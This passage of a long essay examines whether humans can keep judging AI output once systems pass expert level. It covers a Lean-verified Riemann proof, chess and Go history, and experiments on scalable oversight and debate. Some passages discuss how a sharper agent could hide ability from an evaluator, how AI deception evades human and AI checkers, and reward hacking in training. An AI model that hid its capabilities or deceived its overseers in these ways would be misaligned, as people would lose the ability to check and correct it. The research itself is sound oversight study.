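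On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

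Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted the results of his checks as they came in. He reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC, Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17, and nanoda had accepted the whole proof by 19:06. The proof depended only on the three standard axioms, and its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which ruled out tampering with the definitions there.

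On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof of the generalised hypothesis. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had not used AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months reading it. Within about eight hours, several people who checked the draft with AI models had reported problems, as Vakil noted in an update.

On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its library certified Alpöge's proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's questions in order. The theorem's statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it. This is especially reassuring because it means nobody had shaped the statement to make the proof easier. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement,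 and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the export.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own checks that day with the same result. He and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. Relying on it would be a weakness if theirs were the only checks, but Rubinstein published his scripts and many other people had run the proof themselves.

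On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same five theorems, stated word for word as in the original, and that all six kernels had accepted it by the next day. At fifty lines a page it would fill about 1,500 pages, which a person could conceivably read. A 300,000-line edition is meant to be easier to follow.

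### What people had understood by early December

The argument has a fairly simple outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the Lean code, divides it into one hard estimate and two steps of a more familiar kind:

1. The hard estimate concerns certain weighted sums over the primes. For any small ε, it keeps them below a ceiling of x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every point between Y and Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes.
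2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the sums break through a ceiling of this kind, so there can be no such zero.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right. There are none on the right, so all of them lie on the line.

The proof gets the estimate by chaining about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and combining them with results from several other parts of number theory.

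Rubinstein began writing an explanation almost at once, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. He posted 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day. His draft shows in the language of classical number theory how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main inequality. It reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, so it does not prove the inequality itself. The draft identifies what it takes from the Lean code.

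On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into Cambridge's main mathematics lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A day later, Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) shortened the derivation further, drawing on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work, and stated the remaining estimate more compactly. Holtz says in the abstract that the paper does not derive the central arithmetic bound.

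By about 4 December, mathematicians knew exactly what the theorem said, could explain why it follows from the hard estimate, and had a map of the tools used to prove that estimate. But nobody seems to have published a proof of the estimate that a person could follow from beginning to end. Alpöge had directed the work but was not an expert in some of the mathematics that Claude introduced. Everyone's reason for believing the hardest part was that computers had checked it. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expected it to take years to distil the ideas, and two weeks of progress on the easier parts gives no reason to doubt him.

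### The Kepler conjecture

Before the Riemann proof, mathematicians had already faced others that they could not check by reading. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to work through more cases than people could check by hand. The Kepler conjecture later raised the same problem. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that combined roughly 300 pages of argument with a large body of computer calculations.

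The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it, and that they had no energy left to continue. The journal published it in 2005 anyway. Hales was dissatisfied and had by then started a project to write a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

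| Theorem | Formal proof finished | Lines | Did a human proof exist first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | about 500,000 | yes |
| Densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions | March 2026 | about 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | yes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 13 million | yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 17 million, later cut to 76,000 | no |

Hales estimates that the Kepler project took about 20 years of human work, a rate of 25,000 lines per working year. At that rate the Fermat proof would have taken 520 working years, and Anthropic's system wrote it in 11 days. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because much of what it writes is padding, as Sernau's version of the Riemann proof shows. But even a proof one hundredth as long would have taken the Kepler team five years of work.

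Hales's case supports using formal proof when a proof has too much detail for referees to check. It is a poor guide to the Riemann case in another respect, because Hales could explain his strategy. The Riemann hypothesis has a computer-checked proof, but the explanation is still to come.

### Whether certainty is enough

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and for its reliability in support of science and civilisation. On that view, a checked proof provides most of what anyone needs. He also responds to the worry that Lean's logic might be unsound. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic of Lean's type, and how to translate a version of that logic back, given some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have little reason to doubt Lean's logic. Programming errors, like the one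 in the Collatz episode, are a more realistic danger, and using several independent checkers reduces it.

The case against trusting proofs that only a computer has checked is older than Lean. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians become sure of a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, retell it and use it, and find mistakes along the way. They were writing about proofs that computer programs are correct, which were so long and mechanical that nobody would read them. They thought nobody would have good reason to believe them either. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) cites their paper and calls automated proof-solving "the same old dead end".

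The Riemann proof is awkward for this argument, because the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it within a day, before anyone had read it. People did apply a social process, but to the computer check rather than the proof itself. They compiled the code on different machines, compared the statement with one that experts had already vetted, and ran checkers written by different programmers. These steps are a good way to find out whether a theorem is true, but they don't do the other things that reading does, such as showing which ideas might work on another problem.

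De Toffoli and Duede focus on that second point in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026). They see a proof as something people can grasp and pass on, which lets a reader see why the theorem holds instead of taking someone's word for it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards believing them as basically an appeal to authority.

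They are right that something is missing, but "empty" goes too far. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. The test is now certain to be right, and people can benefit from it without understanding the proof. Mathematicians have also long trusted results outside their own specialities, as De Toffoli and Duede accept. Hardly anyone who uses the classification of finite simple groups has read the whole proof. A Lean proof can also be the start of an explanation, as Rubinstein's and Holtz's work shows.

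A result can have an AI author and still be readable. Earlier in 2026, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a single explicit formula in three variables. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that other people verified it in Isabelle within a day and that Terence Tao wrote an explanation. The Riemann proof is hard to understand largely because it is long and draws on many fields.

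### When the paper and the code disagree

A written paper with Lean code attached may not give a reader both certainty and understanding, because Lean can accept the code while the written proof is wrong. In one example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression equals 1. Asked to turn this proof into Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, but the written one was still wrong.

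Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's proof, announced in September, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. They argue that the paper needs refereeing like any other because the Lean code doesn't show that its proof is correct, though they don't say the paper is wrong.

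This doesn't affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof reaches it by a different route. The risk is that a mathematician will build on the paper's four-derivative estimate, believing that a computer has checked it. They also argue that no algorithm can translate prose faithfully in every case. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show much about how often an AI system will mistranslate an ordinary paper, but that rate could be measured.

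A prose account of a Lean proof may misdescribe it, and no compiler would reveal the error. Alpöge's release avoided this problem by having no paper, but the explanations people are now writing will bring it back. Rubinstein's numbered hypotheses are a sensible precaution because they show readers where his own argument stops.

### The four dates for formal proofs

- **(a) Parity: between March and September 2026** for turning known proofs into Lean. The sphere-packing proof supports the earlier date and Fermat's Last Theorem the later one. For finding new proofs, the dates are the same as for proofs in prose.
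- **(b) The best humans stop competing: September 2026, provisionally.** No human team could write millions of lines in 11 days. People still do much of the work of choosing and vetting the definitions in Mathlib, where speed matters less.
- **(c) Unaided judgement becomes unreliable: before parity.** The Kepler referees had already reached their limit with a proof by two people. For proofs of millions of lines there was never a judging window. Experts can still judge the statement of a theorem, although the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups make even that a serious job.
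- **(d) External check: yes, and a very strong one.** It establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the checkers work. People still have to judge whether the statement and its definitions mean what they should, whether a written account matches the code, and which theorems are worth proving.

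## How the six cases compare, and why they differ

In only three of the six fields could experts still judge AI output after it reached expert level. They have since lost that ability in chess and Go, but they can still judge mathematical proofs written in prose. In poker, protein structure and programming, experts could not reliably judge the fine points even before AI systems reached expert level.

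The table has two entries each for programming and mathematics because the dates differ so much within each field. "Strong" means a public record or a direct measurement leaves little doubt about a date. "Fair" means the evidence has a known gap, such as a short match, and "weak" means the evidence is indirect.

| Field | (a) Parity | (b) Best humans stop competing | (c) Unaided judgement unreliable | Judging window | (d) External check |
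| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | May 1997 (fair) | December 2006 (strong) | 1997–2006 (fair) | 0 to 9 years | game results |
| Go | March 2016 (fair) | May 2017 (strong) | March 2016 to January 2017 (fair) | 0 to 10 months | game results |
| Poker, two players, no limit | May 2015 to January 2017 (strong) | January 2017 (strong) | before parity (weak) | none for close decisions | winnings over many hands |
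| Protein structure, single chains | November 2020 (strong) | by 2022 (fair) | before parity (weak) | none for fine detail | laboratory experiments |
| Programs: correctness | September 2025 (strong) | July 2026 (fair) | before parity (fair) | none for subtle faults | hidden tests |
| Programs: quality | not by September 2025 (fair) | no date | not shown (weak) | not yet begun | none |
| Research proofs in prose | May to October 2026 (fair) | no date | not yet (fair) | 2 to 7 months so far | none without a formal proof |
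| Formal proofs | March to September 2026 (strong) | September 2026 (fair) | before parity (strong) | none for very long proofs | proof checkers |

Column (c) has the weakest evidence, because hardly anyone has tested top experts with planted errors. Changes in how people judge chess moves give a little more support for the chess range. *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy* (2007) examined a run of 18 moves by a world champion that Bobby Fischer had found suspicious. It used chess programs to judge whether the moves were good, since it would be "presumptuous for mere mortals" to second-guess a champion.

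### How much the definitions matter

Other reasonable definitions change the lengths a great deal.

| Period measured | Chess | Go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From parity in a match until unaided judgement fails | 0 to 9 years | 0 to 10 months |
| From parity in a match until the best humans stop competing | 9½ years | 14 months |
| From a later parity date until unaided judgement fails | none | none |
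| From parity in a match until people add nothing to an engine | 17 to 20 years | unknown |

The later parity dates are 2006 for chess, when a program's rating first passed the best human's, and 2017 for Go, when Ke Jie lost. Experts had already made significant errors in judging the programs' play by then, so if parity is dated this way, there was no period after it when they could still judge that play reliably.

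For proofs in prose, the length of the window depends on whether the standard considers the volume of output. If the window closes when proofs arrive faster than experts can read them, it closed on 6 October 2026 with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, at most five months after parity. A looser standard, which only requires experts to catch gross blunders, would be hard to apply to chess and Go today because the top programs make so few.

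### A long climb and a short window

Programs took much longer to rise through the range of human skill than to move beyond it. In chess, AI Impacts estimates that the rise took about 49 years, from a beginner's rating of roughly 800 in 1957 to the best human's in 2006. For Go, Grace gives more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. For limit poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years, from above-average play in 1997 to superhuman play in 2015. The poker figure is on the long side because it runs until researchers had solved the game, and programs were already level with professionals by 2008.

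Even the longest estimate of the judging window is less than a fifth as long as the climb to expert level in chess, and less than 3% as long in Go. So slow progress towards expert level doesn't mean that experts will have a long time to judge what comes next. In chess, the climb took longer mostly because it covered about 2,100 rating points, while experts seem to lose the ability to judge a program once it is a few hundred points ahead of them. Go programs also began improving far faster just as they reached expert level.

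### The gap divided by the rate

A simple model combines distance and speed. Let G be the lead in Elo points at which an expert can no longer judge a system's output, and let r be the number of points the system gains in a year. The length of the window is then

W = G / r.

Nobody has measured G, so the calculations below use an assumed value of 300 points. An expert that far behind the system would score about 15% in games against it.

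*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, about half of it from faster hardware. The rates of improvement for AlphaGo come from the ratings Silver and colleagues gave its successive versions.

| Programs and period | Points gained per year | Window if G is 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess programs, four decades to 2013 | 50 | 6 years |
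| Chess programs, 2006 to 2020 | 47 | 6.4 years |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 to March 2016 | 1,430 | 2.5 months |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 to January 2017 | 1,340 | 2.7 months |
| AlphaGo, January to October 2017 | 440 | 8 months |

These lengths fall within the ranges consistent with the record, which are five to nine years for quiet positions in chess and up to ten months for Go. But this is a weak test of the model, because any G from 250 to 450 would fit the chess range and any G up to about 1,100 would fit Go. If G is the same in both games, the model predicts that Go's window should have been about one twenty-seventh as long as that of chess, whatever the value of G.

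The starting date matters as much as G. Counting six years from Deep Blue's win gives 2003 as the date when experts' judgement failed, which is plausible, but counting from the 2006 rating crossover gives 2012, which is much too late. For Go, if Lee Sedol's rating of about 3,540 is comparable with AlphaGo's, the program passed him early in 2016 and was 300 points ahead by about April. That would put the March match near the end of the window, which fits the mixed performance of the professional commentators.

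Rates of improvement don't stay constant. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows ratings rising roughly in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to four years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size would use up four years of a six-year window at once.

Progress in Go came with even less warning. Grace's 2013 report found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. One stone, the usual difference between neighbouring amateur ranks, is worth very roughly 100 to 300 Elo points. In 2014, the model would therefore have predicted a window of one to three years. DeepMind (2017) rated Crazy Stone, an earlier program, about 1,200 points below the first AlphaGo. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) put the best chess program about 600 points above the world champion, twenty years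 after Deep Blue. AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,600 points above Lee's rating only 19 months after the Seoul match.

The gap also depends on the task, and no single value of G could describe all four tasks in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025). The paper estimated how often an AI model could successfully oversee another that was 400 points stronger in general ability. The overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% when looking for a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a game called Wargames.

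How well a weaker judge does also depends on the question. Crafty seemed able to rank champions even though it couldn't reliably judge their individual moves. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* is more skeptical, because Crafty's ranking varied with its search depth, and asks for a justification of using such a weak judge at all.

The model also leaves out experts' own improvement. Go experts did improve, but far too slowly to matter at the rates AlphaGo improved. Outside games, there is usually no Elo scale to apply the model to. In poker, protein structure and programming, G was zero or less for fine judgements. The model allows for such values but cannot explain them.

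### Whether checking is easier than doing

If checking were always much easier than doing, G would be large in all six cases. Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking is generally easier. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and managers can assess employees in far less time than the work takes. He also argued that any game worth watching must let spectators see who is ahead.

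His most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of submissions at random, which is about the NeurIPS acceptance rate, would agree 62% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

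Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, went further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Chess and Go don't support Leike's point about spectators. Anyone can see who won, but professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, and Kasparov resigned a game he could probably have drawn. The reason is that a chess position offers around 30 legal moves, so a player who could reliably pick the better of any two could find the best one with 29 comparisons. Finding a move therefore takes at most about thirty times as much work as judging one, and a champion who can no longer find the program's moves will soon have trouble judging them.

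Proofs are different, because nobody could find a five-page proof by checking every possible five-page text. But a referee can follow a proof she would never have found. This is probably the main reason people can still judge AI proofs written in prose, when they so quickly lost the ability to judge AI moves in Go.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people overestimate how easy checking is because the problems they have in mind were chosen for having answers that are easy to check. He gives a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

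A commenter replied that someone who delegates work can send back a program she can't follow and ask for one that obviously stops. Mathematicians do much the same when they ask for a formal proof instead of trying to read 250,000 pages. Another commenter objected that this is risky when someone is trying to deceive the checker, because a bad program may look obviously fine.

Much of the discussion then focused on whether people can easily confirm a flaw once someone points it out. Leike relies on this being true in his talk, where he says a bug is much easier to confirm than to find. One participant knew of no software attack that was hard to recognise once explained, and asked for examples. Another answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, but could look for them in fields where ground truth is available.

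The long chess endings are such an example. If a critic says a move throws away a win that would take 500 more moves, no grandmaster can confirm it by reasoning, although a tablebase can demonstrate the win by playing it out. Most of the other evidence supports Leike. Three referees could confirm that ChatGPT had cited a theorem that doesn't exist, and specialists accepted that the structure of MsbA was wrong once they had a conflicting structure to compare it with.

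In the MsbA case, the hard part was finding the flaw unprompted, which fits Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He argues that most things in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known to look for them. Buyers don't look, so manufacturers have little reason to improve. He also imagines a project that fails if any one of its 100 workers makes a mistake. After a failure, a worker may not know whether her own part was at fault. Similarly, a player who loses a chess game may not know which move was at fault.

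A critic of Wentworth's essay reported the opposite experience, saying that in popular products he mostly discovers good ideas he hadn't noticed. Neither offers a systematic count. The disagreement may also be partly about what counts as judging a product well, since a buyer can choose the better of two fridges and still miss a flaw that both share.

Leike accepts several exceptions. Inputs built to deceive can be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. If reviewers aren't allowed to run a piece of code because it might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* adds that selecting work that looks promising to reviewers also selects work that fools them, as it did with the students in the RLHF experiment.

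The cases fit a narrower claim than Christiano's. Checking is much easier than doing when someone can say in advance what a right answer must satisfy, and people or machines can test the answer step by step. A proof meets both conditions, but a single poker bet or a plausible protein shape judged by eye meets neither. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a similar middle position on AI safety research, some parts of which seem easier to evaluate than others.

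### Cost, length and quantity

The argument that checking work is easier than doing it usually compares the effort each would take a person. That comparison matters less once a machine does the work. In the second First Proof test, grading ChatGPT's answers cost far more than producing them. Even if a mathematician can check a proof with a hundredth of the effort needed to find it, checking now costs more than having a machine produce the proof.

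External checks also differ in how long they take, from seconds of computing for a contest program to days of play in poker and weeks of laboratory work for protein designs.

An automatic check reduces the need for human judgement, but it also tends to shorten the time during which experts can judge AI output. In the model, it raises r. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training and learned from each result, which was possible only because a computer could score them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei considers tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify especially important now that this kind of training works more generally.

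Such checks may cover only part of what people want. Wei points out that anyone can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, although building it took engineers years. But a visitor can't see whether the site is secure or whether other programmers can maintain it.

Whether people can shorten or explain the output also matters. A proof consists of reasons, so mathematicians can look for a shorter version or rewrite the hard parts, and they have begun to do both with the Riemann proof. They may eventually be able to judge a proof that nobody could when it appeared. A predicted protein shape comes with a confidence score but no argument. Chess moves fall in between. Experts can often work out the point of a surprising move, but they have found nothing to simplify in a win of several hundred moves.

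The quantity of output matters only where a person has to inspect each item. No one needed to watch AlphaGo Zero's millions of games, and biologists rely on confidence scores for most predicted protein structures. Proofs in prose and software quality have no comparable substitute for a human reader, so the amount of output that can be judged depends on how much people can review.

### Measuring systems above human level

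After grandmasters could no longer grade engines, people still knew that the engines were improving. Manheim attributes this to competition. People can rank engines by their results against one another, however far the engines are above the best human. In most fields, which have no such contest, people usually score AI systems against experts' answers.

He gives the example of a system that detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. If doctors' readings were the standard, the system's answer would count as a mistake unless somebody checked a year later whether the patient had developed the disease. Treatments could be worse, because doctors might reject a good recommendation that looked wrong, and nobody would find out that it would have worked. Tests with a maximum score also stop being informative once the best humans and the best systems both get full marks, as they did at the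 2026 mathematical olympiad.

The six cases mostly support his view, but competition also works a little beyond board games. AtCoder's heuristic contests and CASP also rank systems without relying on anyone's opinion of the output. But a ranking reflects only the opponents and tasks that the systems have faced, so rankings didn't reveal the weaknesses of KataGo and the 2016 poker programs.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) proves a general limit on what any evaluator can certify. The theory starts from the fact that an evaluator A can't distinguish everything. If P(s) is what A perceives when shown s, then A can't tell s from s′ when P(s) = P(s′). Inputs that A can't tell apart form a class, and these classes partition the set of all possible inputs. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can separate every pair of inputs that the other can.

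Suppose an examiner who can't tell red from green, but can tell both from blue, tests other people's vision with coloured cards. Someone who confuses red with blue has to give the same answer for both cards, so she will notice that one is wrong. Someone with full colour vision can pass by naming the colours as she sees them, but she can't distinguish him from someone who shares her colour blindness. A pass therefore shows that a person sees at least as much as the examiner, but not how much more. Harder cards don't help, because she still has to grade the answers with her own eyes.

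The proof assumes that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives at that moment, with no memory of earlier questions. It shows that a sharper agent could hide its extra ability, but not that it would want to or know how. It is also about drawing distinctions, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient.

With those limits, the theory helps explain why people can lose the ability to judge AI output without noticing. A pass from an evaluator who misses relevant differences looks the same as a pass from one who can detect them. An external check helps because it can detect finer differences. An experiment, for example, can distinguish two protein models that look equally good to a crystallographer. But external checks miss some differences too. A draw in correspondence chess doesn't distinguish a perfect player from a nearly perfect one.

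Mahran also proves that an extra evaluator adds something only if it can tell apart a pair that all the existing ones confuse. The freestyle amateurs' chess engines met this condition when they disagreed, but a second Go program with the same blind spot as KataGo would not have.

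## What experiments show about judging with AI help

People who can't judge an AI system's work on their own may be able to do so with help from another AI model. Testing whether the help works requires knowing the right answers, and when a system outperforms every expert, nobody knows them all. Researchers have therefore mostly studied people who know less than the model, using questions that experts can already answer.

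### Sandwiching

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. In her example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model, without asking a doctor or reading medical literature. Doctors then judge how well the group did. If a method keeps passing such tests, people have some reason to trust it later, when no expert can check the result.

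Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using answer keys instead of experts. Ten paid participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chatbot. Half worked on specialised exam questions. The other half answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, including reading time.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
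| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants beat the model by asking it for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or by asking for a quotation they could look up in the story. But they were overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

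The participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. People supervising a model that knows more than anyone else won't have that feedback on most questions. The researchers excluded one participant from each task who had scored higher unaided than the model. The design requires this, but the exclusion removes the people whom the model was least likely to help.

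### Combining human and AI answers

The 2022 model got a third of the questions wrong, so people had many errors to correct. Three later studies used stronger models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) recruited over 420 participants for questions on specialised knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting lies and unsafe plans by AI agents. Rishub Jain worked on all three studies, so they use similar methods and are not fully independent.

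| Study | People alone, by vote | AI alone | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | no gain on average |

The combination clearly beat the AI only in the fact-checking study. There the AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers took the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They kept its verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people. The gain from such a rule is

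gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them).

The rule sent people the 15% of sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, while people who could see the search results and quotations it had found were right on 84.5%. Because people did better on these sentences, the rule raised overall accuracy by about 3.5 points.

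In the study by Xu and colleagues, confidence was a much poorer guide. On the three deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of all questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The best rule gained 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain.

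Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement from combining human and AI answers, but no reliable way to achieve it. People were right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A rule that picks the human answer in a fraction h of the first group and a fraction f of the second changes accuracy by 12.7h − 15.5f points compared with always using Sonnet's answer. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss would therefore lower accuracy by 1.4 points. The researchers tried 260 set-ups. Even when they used the rule that did best on the test questions in each set-up, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

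People did have something to contribute. Their errors overlapped less with a model's errors than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped with each other. A group of ordinary people would therefore have been a more useful partner for a model than a second model, if anyone could tell when to listen to them.

### How often people defer wrongly

Showing people an AI's answers tends to make them worse at correcting its errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6%, or about 220 fewer corrections over the whole set. When Gemini instead helped by splitting each question into parts, the share of its errors that groups corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy changed by two percentage points or less in either case, so it did not reveal these drops.

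Misplaced trust explains only part of this. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the assistants had no access to web search, which made some of their suggestions worse than the answers they were compared with. But people also passed over good suggestions. In a lie-detection task, the assistant's top candidate was sometimes wrong when another on the list was right. In those cases, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though the list was in random order. People also recognised fewer unsafe plans, 81.2% of the detailed ones instead of 89.7%.

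Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. On questions where the AI had little confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Splitting questions into parts failed completely at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, the model doing the splitting produced subtasks about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

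The form of help matters a good deal. In the fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled. People who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right (79.3% compared with 71.3% unaided) and no worse when it was wrong. In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything made them less accurate than they were alone.

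### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the largest recent test, with 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, assigned to argue for one answer whether or not it was right, lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 48.8%. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI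 Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found a gain from debate, of 6.9%, and a small loss from a single adviser.

The improvement in the 2026 test is unlikely to be luck, but the percentages imply a group of only about 92 people, and at that size 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing between two answers. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Several AI models weaker than the debaters got around 85% or more of the same questions right before reading any debate, so a person would probably have done better by asking one of them than by judging the debate.

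That comparison is usually missing. An oversight method can easily do better than an adviser who must defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a harder comparison in two studies, in which people could consult a strong model that gave its own opinion. Adding the researchers' oversight methods did not improve on this. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern leading model in which any oversight method had done so.

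The most encouraging early results came from experiments that hid information from the judge. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, let debaters read a story and quote from it to a judge who couldn't read it. Michael's judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after hearing one adviser. Khan's human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between models, compared with 60% with no help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 and found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the early gain came from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see. Quotations wouldn't help a grandmaster judge an engine's move, because he can already see the whole board and what he lacks is skill.

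Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the only judge:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. A second copy writes a short critique of it.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

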